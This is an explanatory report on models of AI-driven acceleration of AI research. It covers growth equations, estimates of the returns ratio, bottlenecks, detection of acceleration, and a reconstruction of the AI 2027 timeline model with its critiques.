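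Ord describes several possible ceilings on an intelligence explosion. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic system. The energy available in the solar system is another limit, since expanding to other stars would be slow. Silicon chips or neural networks may level off far below what other designs could achieve, and some skills may lack suitable training data. An explosion might also stall earlier because of weaknesses in the AI system that started it. The level it reached would then be weak evidence of the highest possible intelligence, and two explosions could end at very different levels.

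Standard economic growth models leave out this last phase. In a model built from powers of A, returns diminish at the same rate at every scale, so growth may become very slow but never stops. Ord's alternative subtracts a second term from the growth equation:

dA/dt = f(A) − g(A)

The second term is negligible at first but grows until it equals f(A), and then A stops rising. Nobody has measured g(A) for AI research, so the equation describes a plateau but doesn't predict its height.

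### How much retraining could slow a feedback loop

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* in 2025. The note examines one source of delay in AI development, the time needed to train a new model, which was then about three months for a leading model. It uses a semi-endogenous growth model, in which new ideas become harder to find as technology advances, and describes its results as rough.

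In the central case, the efficiency of AI software has to double five times before research goes twice as fast. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also halve the training time. They can do this by using one further doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, instead of a more capable one. The pace of progress then doubles after every six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the requirement to two.

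Forethought also built a spreadsheet model of a sudden transition, in which AI takes over all AI research while training still takes 100 days. In the main example, the model reaches infinity in about 5 months without retraining and about 16 months with it. With a faster feedback loop, the times are 1.3 and 4.6 months. If training runs start at 30 days instead of 100, the slowdown from retraining falls from a factor of about three to about two. The delay is much larger than in the central case because the central case lets training times shorten gradually before AI takes over all the research.

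Both of Forethought's models still accelerate towards infinity, but this does not contradict Ord, because neither tests what happens when training reaches a minimum duration. The first assumes that developers can keep halving the training time, which makes the total time finite. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could cause a much longer delay if developers cannot spread the work over enough chips at once. The second model, a spreadsheet, has no separate generations because it retrains the AI continuously and uses the gains as they arrive. Forethought also expects real growth to reach some limit before infinity.

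Forethought's work does answer the claim that retraining would prevent acceleration altogether, but Ord's claim is weaker than that. It also points out that developers can improve a system without retraining it from scratch, for example through better tools or more efficient use of chips. These improvements could shorten the early rounds considerably, even if Ord is right that they would eventually run out.

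### What changes for a forecast of the next few years

The part of Ord's objection that matters most for near-term forecasts is the minimum generation time. Suppose each round of development doubles capability, the first round takes 12 months, and each later round takes 20% less time than the one before. Without a minimum, the singularity comes after 60 months. The table shows how many months it takes to reach various capability levels with different minimum generation times.

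| Growth since start | No minimum | 1-month minimum | 3-month minimum | Always 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128-fold | 47 months | 47 | 47 | 84 |
| 1,024-fold | 54 | 54 | 56 | 120 |
| About a millionfold | 59 | 64 | 86 | 240 |
| About a trillionfold | 60 | 84 | 146 | 480 |

A three-month minimum delays a thousandfold increase by only about three months, but it turns a five-year forecast of a trillionfold increase into a twelve-year one. The objection therefore does little to weaken a forecast of rapid progress before the last, nearly vertical stretch of the hyperbola, unless the minimum is close to developers' current generation times.

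Ord also cautions that faster research could be dangerous even if growth remained exponential and there were no singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the underlying trend, society would face a decade's progress every year. The gap between a leading company and a rival a few months behind would widen, and there would be less time to learn from the harm done by moderately capable systems.

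A forecaster who accepts the objection needs estimates of how quickly generation times are falling and how far they can fall. Ord proposes that governments could require leading AI companies to report generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. The gap between public releases is a poor substitute because companies may use an improved model for research long before they sell it. Forethought put that gap at one to two years when training took about three months.

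## Growth models of automated AI research

Solomonoff's equations, like Kremer's, assume that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast and that new ideas never get harder to find. Economists now replace these assumptions with two parameters they try to estimate. Whether automated AI research leads to a singularity then depends on the ratio of the two parameters, and much of the dispute is about the value of that ratio.

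### From research effort to a hyperbola

The model starts with an equation for how research produces ideas:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β)·E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, roughly the capability that developers can get out of a fixed amount of computing power. E is the research effort that goes into improving it. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

(dA/dt)/A = E^λ/A^β

The parameter λ measures the returns to research effort. At λ = 1, doubling E doubles the growth rate. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1 and the gain is smaller. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With constant effort, every doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, so at β = 1 each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

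Automation changes this because better software also supplies more research. Suppose AI systems do all the work and their effort rises in proportion to software quality, so that E = kA for some constant k. Then

dA/dt = k^λ·A^(1 + λ − β)

The growth exponent is p = 1 + λ − β, and growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β. Forecasters usually express this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns ratio. Doubling software quality doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. When r is 1, these effects cancel and growth is exponential. When r is below 1, growth continues but its rate falls.

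### A singularity after nineteen months

In September 2026, 22 authors led by Alan Chan and Christoph Winter applied this model in a working paper, which GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarizes. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They point out that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI systems today, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more because a company can run many copies of one system.

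Chan and colleagues' central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, according to Li and colleagues, who took the model from the paper's supplementary material. These give a growth exponent of 1.39 and, by coincidence, nearly the same value for r. A λ of 1.40 is high because it implies that doubling research effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas larger teams usually duplicate some work. One possible justification is that better software provides smarter researchers as well as more of them.

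Each doubling of A speeds up research by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 24% less time. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The following ones take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and the whole series adds up to

t* = 4.5/0.237 = 19 months

The 19 months are counted from the full automation of AI research, not from today. After nine doublings, which take 17 months, software is 512 times as good and research is more than ten times as fast. A year's progress at the original pace then takes about five weeks, a figure from the paper that 董 highlights for Chinese readers in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. The infinitely many remaining doublings take less than two months in total.

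The date of the singularity also depends on what "a doubling time of 4.5 months" means. In most of their calculations, Li and colleagues take it to describe the initial growth rate. On that reading, research speeds up during the first doubling, which takes only 3.9 months, and the singularity comes after 16.7 months instead of 19.

Chan and colleagues treat the singularity as the point where the model breaks down. They accept that physical limits must eventually push r below 1, and that some research steps must happen in sequence. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that they also warn that limited hardware, work that resists automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. It adds that Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz signed in a personal capacity. The GovAI summary makes a stronger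 case for the feedback loop, citing preliminary evidence that it could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

### Estimating r

Researchers usually estimate r from the past, when people did the research. If research effort and software quality both grew at steady rates, then E^λ/A^β must have stayed constant, which requires λ times the growth rate of effort to equal β times the growth rate of software. Hence

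r = (growth rate of software quality)/(growth rate of research effort)

The ratio r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. The historical data are enough to estimate this ratio, but not λ or β separately.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses this method. They measured software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science, and used the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. Software had probably improved faster than the workforce had grown, which puts r above 1. They concluded that AI systems able to automate all AI research could produce far better systems within months, even without more chips.

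Both growth rates are hard to measure, and a wrong headcount of researchers would affect r as much as a wrong estimate of algorithmic progress. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly from Google DeepMind, cites estimates of algorithmic progress between 3-fold and 6-fold a year. If research effort doubled every year, the lower figure would give an r of 1.6 and the higher one 2.6.

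Chan and colleagues drew on historical data from three areas of AI research, for which the central estimates of r run from about 1.2 to 1.9, according to 董. Li and colleagues also quote a 90% interval from the paper of 0.727 to 2.094 for a single estimate. They fitted a log-normal distribution to this interval, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. By that estimate, there is about a one in four chance of no singularity even if AI takes over all the research and there are no other obstacles. The published estimates are not fully independent, since Davidson and Eth are also among the 22 authors.

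The table shows what different values of r imply if β is 1.01 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| r | Change in each doubling time | Singularity | Software improvement needed to make research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.727 | 21% longer | never | never happens |
| 1 | none | never | never happens |
| 1.05 | 3% shorter | 131 months | about 10^20-fold |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 34 months | 90,000-fold |
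| 1.386 | 24% shorter | 19 months | 370-fold |
| 1.9 | 47% shorter | 10 months | 13-fold |
| 2.094 | 54% shorter | 8 months | 8-fold |

The last column may matter more than the date. At r = 1.9, research becomes ten times as fast after a 13-fold improvement in software, which would take about two years at the past rate of 3 to 6 times a year. At r = 1.05, the same speedup requires software to improve by twenty orders of magnitude, and it seems unlikely that the model would hold over that range. So although a value of r just above 1 produces a singularity in the model, it probably means little acceleration in practice.

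Predicting the date of the singularity requires β as well as r, because the speed of the acceleration depends on λ − β, which equals β(r − 1). If r stays at 1.386 but β is 0.5, each doubling takes only 13% less time than the last, and the singularity comes after 36 months.

### Scarce compute

The historical estimates count people as research effort. AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and a company cannot copy chips the way it copies software. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, cites Epoch AI's figure that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If software efficiency triples every year, it doubles 1.6 times a year, while compute doubles 1.7 times. An estimate that counted only compute as research effort would then give an r of 0.92, too low for a singularity.

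Past growth rates cannot show which measure of effort is right, because researchers and chips increased together. An experiment could separate their effects, for example by giving comparable teams very different amounts of computing power. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who produced the estimates of r that Chan and colleagues used, called for experiments in their 2025 essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

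A small change to the model shows how much compute has to matter before the singularity disappears. Let research effort combine AI labour with a fixed stock of computing power K:

E = (kA)^a·K^(1 − a)

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. Only the AI labour grows with A, so the growth exponent falls to 1 + aλ − β, and growth is hyperbolic only if a exceeds 1/r. At Chan and colleagues' values, a must be above 0.72, so compute must have a weight below 0.28.

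Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year. If that compute falls as fast as software improves, the effective value of K rises with A and the original result holds again. Past gains in the efficiency of experiments and training support this reply. It works less well for experiments that are informative only at the scale of the largest models, because developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train bigger models instead of training the old ones with less compute.

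### Tasks that only people can do

The assumption that E = kA leaves no work for people. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, relax it in a model of the whole economy. AI does some of the tasks in each sector, including research on software and chips. Better technology in one sector helps researchers in others, and higher output pays for more computing power. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

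If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, the threshold for explosive growth is 13% of tasks, and 8% is enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns have historically diminished much less in hardware than elsewhere. In one rough calibration, a singularity follows within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. If automation is only just above the threshold, a singularity could take many decades.

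These results depend on how the model combines tasks. Davidson and colleagues use a Cobb–Douglas function, which raises each task's contribution to a fixed exponent and multiplies the results together, so abundant AI work can always make up for scarce human work. If AI does 20% of the tasks, a millionfold increase in AI workers multiplies output by 1,000,000^0.2, or about 16, even if the human workforce stays the same, and a larger increase would raise output further.

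The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti reject this assumption in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), whose subtitle says that "weak links" tame the growth explosion. In their view, the tasks that AI has not automated hold back the rest. One simple function with this property is

output = 1/(0.2/M + 0.8/H)

M is AI work, H is human work, and both start at 1. However large M becomes, output cannot rise above 1/0.8, a gain of 25%. Each additional AI worker adds less than the last, and growth gradually slows. Software research could have the same problem if people still had to choose the projects or approve each large training run.

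Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but answer that AI can keep taking over new tasks. In the example, the ceiling on output is 1 divided by the human share of tasks. It rises from 1.25 to 12.5 if that share falls from 80% to 8%, and to 125 if it falls to 0.8%. Fast enough automation can therefore offset the bottlenecks. But hyperbolic growth would then require the human share to shrink towards zero by a definite date, so forecasting a singularity would mean forecasting how quickly companies can automate the last few tasks, about which past estimates of r contain no information.

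### How long acceleration could last

The philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. He points out that ideas get harder to find, that a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and that physical resources are finite. He adds that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains in performance. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They expect frictions in a finite system to bend such growth into an S-curve well before the singularity, though they think nobody knows where those frictions would begin in AI research.

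The model already accounts for some of this criticism through β, which represents the growing difficulty of finding ideas. That difficulty rules out acceleration only if it outweighs the returns to effort. Performance gains can also look linear because of the scale used to measure them, as with chess ratings. Physical limits are a sound objection to an actual singularity, but Chan and colleagues concede this.

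The remaining objection concerns how long r stays above 1. Estimates from the past decade cover a period when human researchers were improving fairly young technologies, and λ and β could change once millions of AI systems work through the remaining ideas. If r is 1.386, it has to stay there through a 370-fold improvement for research to become ten times as fast. Thorstad's argument rules out that much acceleration only if diminishing returns get considerably worse within that range. They might, but he does not show that they will.

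### Random dates and late warnings

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a version of the growth equation in which improvements arrive at random moments. Each improvement raises A by the same percentage, and the waits between them tend to get shorter. A singularity still happens if r is above 1 and not otherwise, but its date now has a probability distribution. The table uses Chan and colleagues' parameters and counts months from full automation. Li and colleagues stress that the numbers illustrate their theorems and are not forecasts.

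| Size of each improvement | Mean date | Range from 5% to 95% | Mean time until an observer can detect acceleration | Mean time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The date of the singularity is very uncertain if progress comes from a few large improvements instead of many small ones, which average out. If each improvement doubles A, the standard deviation is 37% of the expected time left, however close the singularity is. Society would therefore have to prepare early. To be 95% likely to be ready in time, a response that takes twelve months must begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In this example the expected doubling time is only 4.5 months at full automation, so the response would have to begin before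 then.

Uncertainty about r widens the range of dates further. If r follows the log-normal distribution described above and is greater than 1, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance that it exceeds five years and a 7% chance that it exceeds ten. The mean is infinite because values of r barely above 1 imply extremely long waits.

The detection times in the table come from a statistical test. An observer knows the initial pace and has to decide whether improvements are arriving at a constant rate, as in exponential growth, or at a rate that rises by a known factor each time. For small improvements, the number n that the observer needs to see is approximately

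n = (12z²)^(1/3)/ℓ^(2/3)

Here ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate after each improvement, which equals (λ − β)·ln(1 + h) for improvements of size h, and z is 1.645 if the observer accepts a 5% chance of error in either direction. For 10% improvements, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.0953 = 0.037, so n is about 29, while the exact answer is 30. Observing that many improvements takes 11.4 months on average, two thirds of the expected time to the singularity.

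A real observer would do worse, because the test assumes the observer knows every improvement, the initial pace and the size of the possible acceleration. Li and colleagues conjecture that not knowing the initial pace would raise the number of observations needed by a factor of about 1.6. For 10% improvements, that would mean 48 observations instead of 30, with about 3 months left. But an observer inside a company might have other evidence, such as direct measurements of how much work AI does.

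Li and colleagues also examine a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it in research. Any such delay removes the singularity for any value of r, which agrees with Ord's result for a fixed generation time. Growth remains extremely fast. With a three-month delay and r at 1.386, the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months in the long run. The proof requires every improvement to be delayed, so it does not cover a system in which some gains, such as better tools, speed up research at once.

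Another way to avoid the singularity is to divert AI labour from making systems more capable to other work, such as safety research. Diverting a constant share only postpones the singularity. If half the labour is diverted, it takes 2.6 times as long to arrive. To prevent it, the share has to rise with capability. At Chan and colleagues' values, growth becomes exponential if the diverted share reaches 47% when A has grown tenfold and 85% when it has grown a thousandfold. Even then, safety research may not keep pace. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, nearly all the labour eventually goes into oversight, but oversight keeps falling further behind because its returns are too weak.

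### How strong the loop is now

In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. That puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is self-sustaining. If this number is comparable to r, it is far below the interval that Chan and colleagues quote.

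Part of the disagreement is about what a larger AI workforce can do. Naam's sequel, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, examines experiments in which many AI agents work in parallel. More agents finish a large number of problems sooner, but their advantage on harder problems shrinks quickly and may level off. If the same holds for AI research, a million copies of a system are worth much less than a million researchers, and λ is well below 1.40. At β = 1.01, any λ below 1.01 rules out a singularity. Naam acknowledges that there are few experiments and that the returns could change.

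According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion by estimating an economic model. They found that each step of AI progress had required more resources than the last and that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but does not exclude one, since Chan and colleagues also assume that ideas get harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, expects AI research to see a jump as sudden as the one in mathematics, where models went from unreliable arithmetic to solving a famous open problem in about three years.

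The laboratories' own figures show rapid automation. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that its systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of AI agents' running time for every human workday. Neither figure measures research effort as the model defines it. An agent may spend a day on something a person would not have bothered to do, and OpenAI noted that more computing power had contributed and that human steering still mattered.

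In November, METR came closer to measuring the effect on progress by estimating that capabilities at Anthropic were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. METR also used scores from unreleased models, which Naam did not have when he saw no sign of acceleration in September. Overall, METR judged that the pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one.

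AI helped mostly by assisting human researchers rather than by working alone. A simple calculation is consistent with this. If AI had done 26% of the work instantly and people had done the rest at their old speed, research would have been only 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up requires AI to accelerate the work that people still lead.

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. This is only weak evidence against the claim that scarce compute already slows the loop, because METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident in its final view. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026),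 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that details of what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR measured. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research effort had risen twelvefold, a λ of 1.40 would make progress about 32 times as fast. A twelvefold increase would produce METR's 1.9-fold speed-up only if λ were about 0.26, which is far too low for a singularity at β = 1.01. According to Infobae, METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. With λ at 1.40, a 1.9-fold speed-up needs only 58% more research effort.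 METR's measurement is therefore consistent with either a feedback loop strong enough for a singularity or one far too weak, depending on how much useful work the AI systems added.

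## How the AI 2027 timeline model worked

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the AI 2027 timeline model in April 2025 as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The model extrapolated METR's time horizons, using a hyperbola in many of its runs, and then moved the forecast earlier to account for AI systems that speed up AI research.

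### The forecast

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted when the leading AI company would first have a superhuman coder, an AI system that does all the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its computing power. The coding includes implementing experiments but not deciding which ones to run. The predicted date is for use inside the company, which could come months before a public release. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption of supplies.

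Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic each chose their own parameters for two methods. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch used only the second method. All of them then gave an overall forecast that allowed for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics. The table shows the median years, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | none |
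| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than any of the overall medians. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the story's authors, had a median of 2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The group presented 2027 as a plausible year and considered it the most likely one. The most likely year came before the median because the distributions were very lopsided, since a superhuman coder could arrive at most two years before 2027 but decades after it.

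Lifland's overall median was two to three years later than his models' medians, because he thought the factors they left out were more likely to delay the superhuman coder than to hasten it. FutureSearch took a similar view. According to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, both groups gave significant probability to some other factor greatly slowing progress.

### Extending the time horizon

The first method estimates how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs and when AI systems will reach it. It uses METR's 80% horizon, which was 15 minutes in early 2025 for the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table lists the inputs.

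| Input | Central value | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 15 minutes | none |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5–9 months |
| Horizon needed, Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Horizon needed, Lifland | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5–30 months |
| Lead of internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25–6 months |

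Horizons are in working time, with 2,000 hours to the year, so Jurkovic's threshold is 250 hours and Lifland's is 20,000.

Lifland first guessed that an AI able to do most real six-month projects could automate a company's coding. He then raised the threshold to ten years on METR's scale, because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real projects and the people METR timed were slower than a company's own experts would be. Jurkovic gave more weight to those people's own horizon, which was only about 90 minutes when they were scored in the same way as the models. An AI might therefore outperform human programmers at many tasks long before its measured horizon reached years.

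The first doubling time was a compromise between several trends. METR had measured a doubling time of about 7 months over 2019–2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 on. The trend on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of programming problems, was 2.5 months. Lifland and Jurkovic considered the long trend more robust but gave the recent ones considerable weight.

They were also unsure whether the doubling time would change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% longer. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. Their main argument for shrinking doubling times was that an AI able to do month-long tasks should need relatively little further progress to do two-month ones.

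In each of many runs, the code drew a value for each uncertain input from a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), chose one of the three growth patterns at random, and calculated when the superhuman coder would arrive. The 10% and the starting horizon of 15 minutes were the same in every run.

### The equation behind the 10% rule

*Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, the version of the forecast on the Alignment Forum, states the 10% rule in one sentence and gives no equation for the curve. The pseudonymous physicist titotal worked out the equation in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

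Let T0 be the first doubling time and α the shrinkage fraction. The second doubling takes (1 − α)·T0, the third (1 − α)²·T0, and so on. The first n doublings together take

t = T0·(1 + (1 − α) + … + (1 − α)^(n − 1)) = T0·(1 − (1 − α)^n)/α

The published code uses this sum. Rearranging it gives the share of the total time that is left after n doublings:

(1 − α)^n = 1 − αt/T0

After n doublings, the horizon is H = H0·2^n, where H0 is the starting horizon. Solving the last equation for n and substituting gives

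H(t) = H0/(1 − αt/T0)^q, with q = ln 2/(−ln(1 − α))

With H0 = 15 minutes, α = 0.1 and T0 = 4.5 months, q is 6.58 and

H(t) = 15 minutes/(1 − t/45)^6.58

where t is in months. This is the standard hyperbola, with a growth exponent of 1.15 and a singularity after 45 months, around the end of 2028. When titotal put 2030 into the formula, the result was a complex number.

The simulation never reaches that point because it stops when the horizon passes the threshold. The table shows how many months this takes before adjusting for AI that speeds up research.

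| Start and threshold | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 | 71 |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 | 168 |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 52.1 | 234 | 44.8 | about 6,400 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. With a constant doubling time, that difference adds 28 months to the forecast, but on the hyperbola it adds only 8 months. Once the horizon reaches ten years, it doubles every 25 days, so even a large disagreement about what a superhuman coder needs has little effect on the date.

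The starting horizon matters just as little. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds could do essentially nothing, and it is 36 doublings behind one with a horizon of 15 minutes. Those doublings would take more than 13 years at a constant pace, but under hyperbolic growth they delay the superhuman coder by only eight months, because the singularity comes after 45 months whatever the starting horizon.

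A Reddit user, mambo-12345, ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. According to titotal, the most likely date was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035. The peak came from the hyperbolic runs, whose dates barely changed, and the later median reflects the runs with constant or lengthening doubling times.

Nobody believed that AI systems had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and the AI Futures Project later replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. But the test does show that the first doubling time largely determines the date on this curve, because the horizon reaches any threshold, however high, within ten times that period. Hyperbolic runs made up 45% of Lifland's total and strongly influence his median, since only another 5% of runs have to reach the threshold before half of them have.

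### Intermediate speedups

The 10% rule describes how progress in AI research lengthens horizons, but it leaves out AI systems that speed up the research itself. Lifland and Jurkovic separately added an intermediate speedup to every run, which represents the help researchers get from AI systems that are not yet superhuman coders.

The forecasters first reinterpreted the months calculated so far as amounts of progress. A "2024-month" is one month of AI progress at the 2024 pace. If research speeds up, a calendar month contains more than one 2024-month. They assumed that half of progress came from better algorithms, which AI can accelerate, and half from more computing power, which it can't.

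Let X be the total progress needed for the superhuman coder, in 2024-months, and x the progress so far. The speed of algorithmic research, v, rises exponentially with the share of the journey completed:

v = v0·(v1/v0)^(x/X)

At the start, v0 is about 1.1, which means that AI already makes algorithmic research about 10% faster. By the time the superhuman coder arrives, v1 is 5.5 in Jurkovic's central case and 8.5 in Lifland's. Averaging this with the unchanged contribution of computing power gives the overall pace:

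dx/dt = (v + 1)/2

The code simulated one day at a time, adding that day's progress and recalculating the speed, until x reached X. The table applies this calculation to the central values. The progress needed includes four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and the last two columns account for the 1.2-month lead of internal models.

| Forecaster and doubling times | Progress needed, in 2024-months | Calendar months | Arrival |
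|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, 10% shorter each time | 33 | 19 | late 2026 |
| Jurkovic, constant | 49 | 28 | summer 2027 |
| Lifland, 10% shorter each time | 41 | 20 | end of 2026 |
| Lifland, constant | 77 | 39 | summer 2028 |

Lifland's median in the full simulation was August 2027, between his two main cases. The AI speedups cut the wait for a superhuman coder roughly in half, but part of that reduction came from a programming error. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain from AI, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5, and then add 1. The published code instead interpolated the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5, which greatly overstated the speedup partway through. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the multiplier was 3.06 instead of 1.87. Lifland and Jurkovic now estimate that the error shifted the median by about nine months.

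The speedups also make the "exponential" runs superexponential in calendar time. In Lifland's central case, each doubling of the horizon takes 4.5 months of research at the 2024 pace. The first doubling takes 4.2 calendar months, but the last one before the threshold takes 1.1, because research has become about four times as fast.

These runs also follow a path to a singularity. With a constant doubling time in 2024-months, x is proportional to the logarithm of the horizon, so v is proportional to a power of the horizon. For Lifland's central values, that power is 0.17. Once AI does most of the accelerating, the horizon therefore grows with an exponent of about 1.17, slightly above the 1.15 from the 10% rule. If the code didn't stop at the superhuman coder, the horizon would become infinite after about 49 months, and correcting the error would postpone this by less than half a year. So about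 90% of Lifland's runs used an equation with a singularity a few years away. He had assigned only 45% to shrinking doubling times, and in the other 45% the singularity came from assumptions about AI research.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland preferred the second method, which replaces the very high thresholds with a list of specific things that METR's tasks leave out. It starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven problems. People given eight hours had a median score of 0.66, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6, counting its best attempt.

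The first step was to forecast when an AI would score 1.5, roughly the level of the best human experts. A logistic curve fitted to past scores, with an assumed ceiling of about 2, reached 1.5 in 2026. Each forecaster used that date to inform their own judgment, and the simulation used those judgments instead of the curve's date. Jurkovic's 80% interval ran from August 2025 to November 2026, while Lifland's and FutureSearch's extended to January 2031.

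The next step is a shorter version of the time-horizon method. In Lifland's central estimate, an AI that reaches 1.5 on RE-Bench would have an 80% horizon of about 2.7 hours. That horizon would have to grow to about 90 hours, at which point the AI could carry out software projects of several weeks with clear instructions and automatic tests. Growing from 2.7 to 90 hours takes only about five doublings. If the doubling time is 3 months when RE-Bench is solved, five doublings take 15 months at a constant pace and about 12 if each is 10% shorter than the last, so the choice of curve matters much less than in the first method.

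The remaining steps are gaps between such a system and a superhuman coder. The forecasters estimated how many months it would take to close each gap at the 2024 pace of progress.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time horizon | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no automatic tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
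| The specialised work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Thirty times the speed, and thirty copies per engineer | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The 18 and 16 months for the time horizon are medians from the simulation, which is why they differ from the simple calculation above. Adding medians understates the median of the total, because a gap can turn out much larger than expected but not much smaller.

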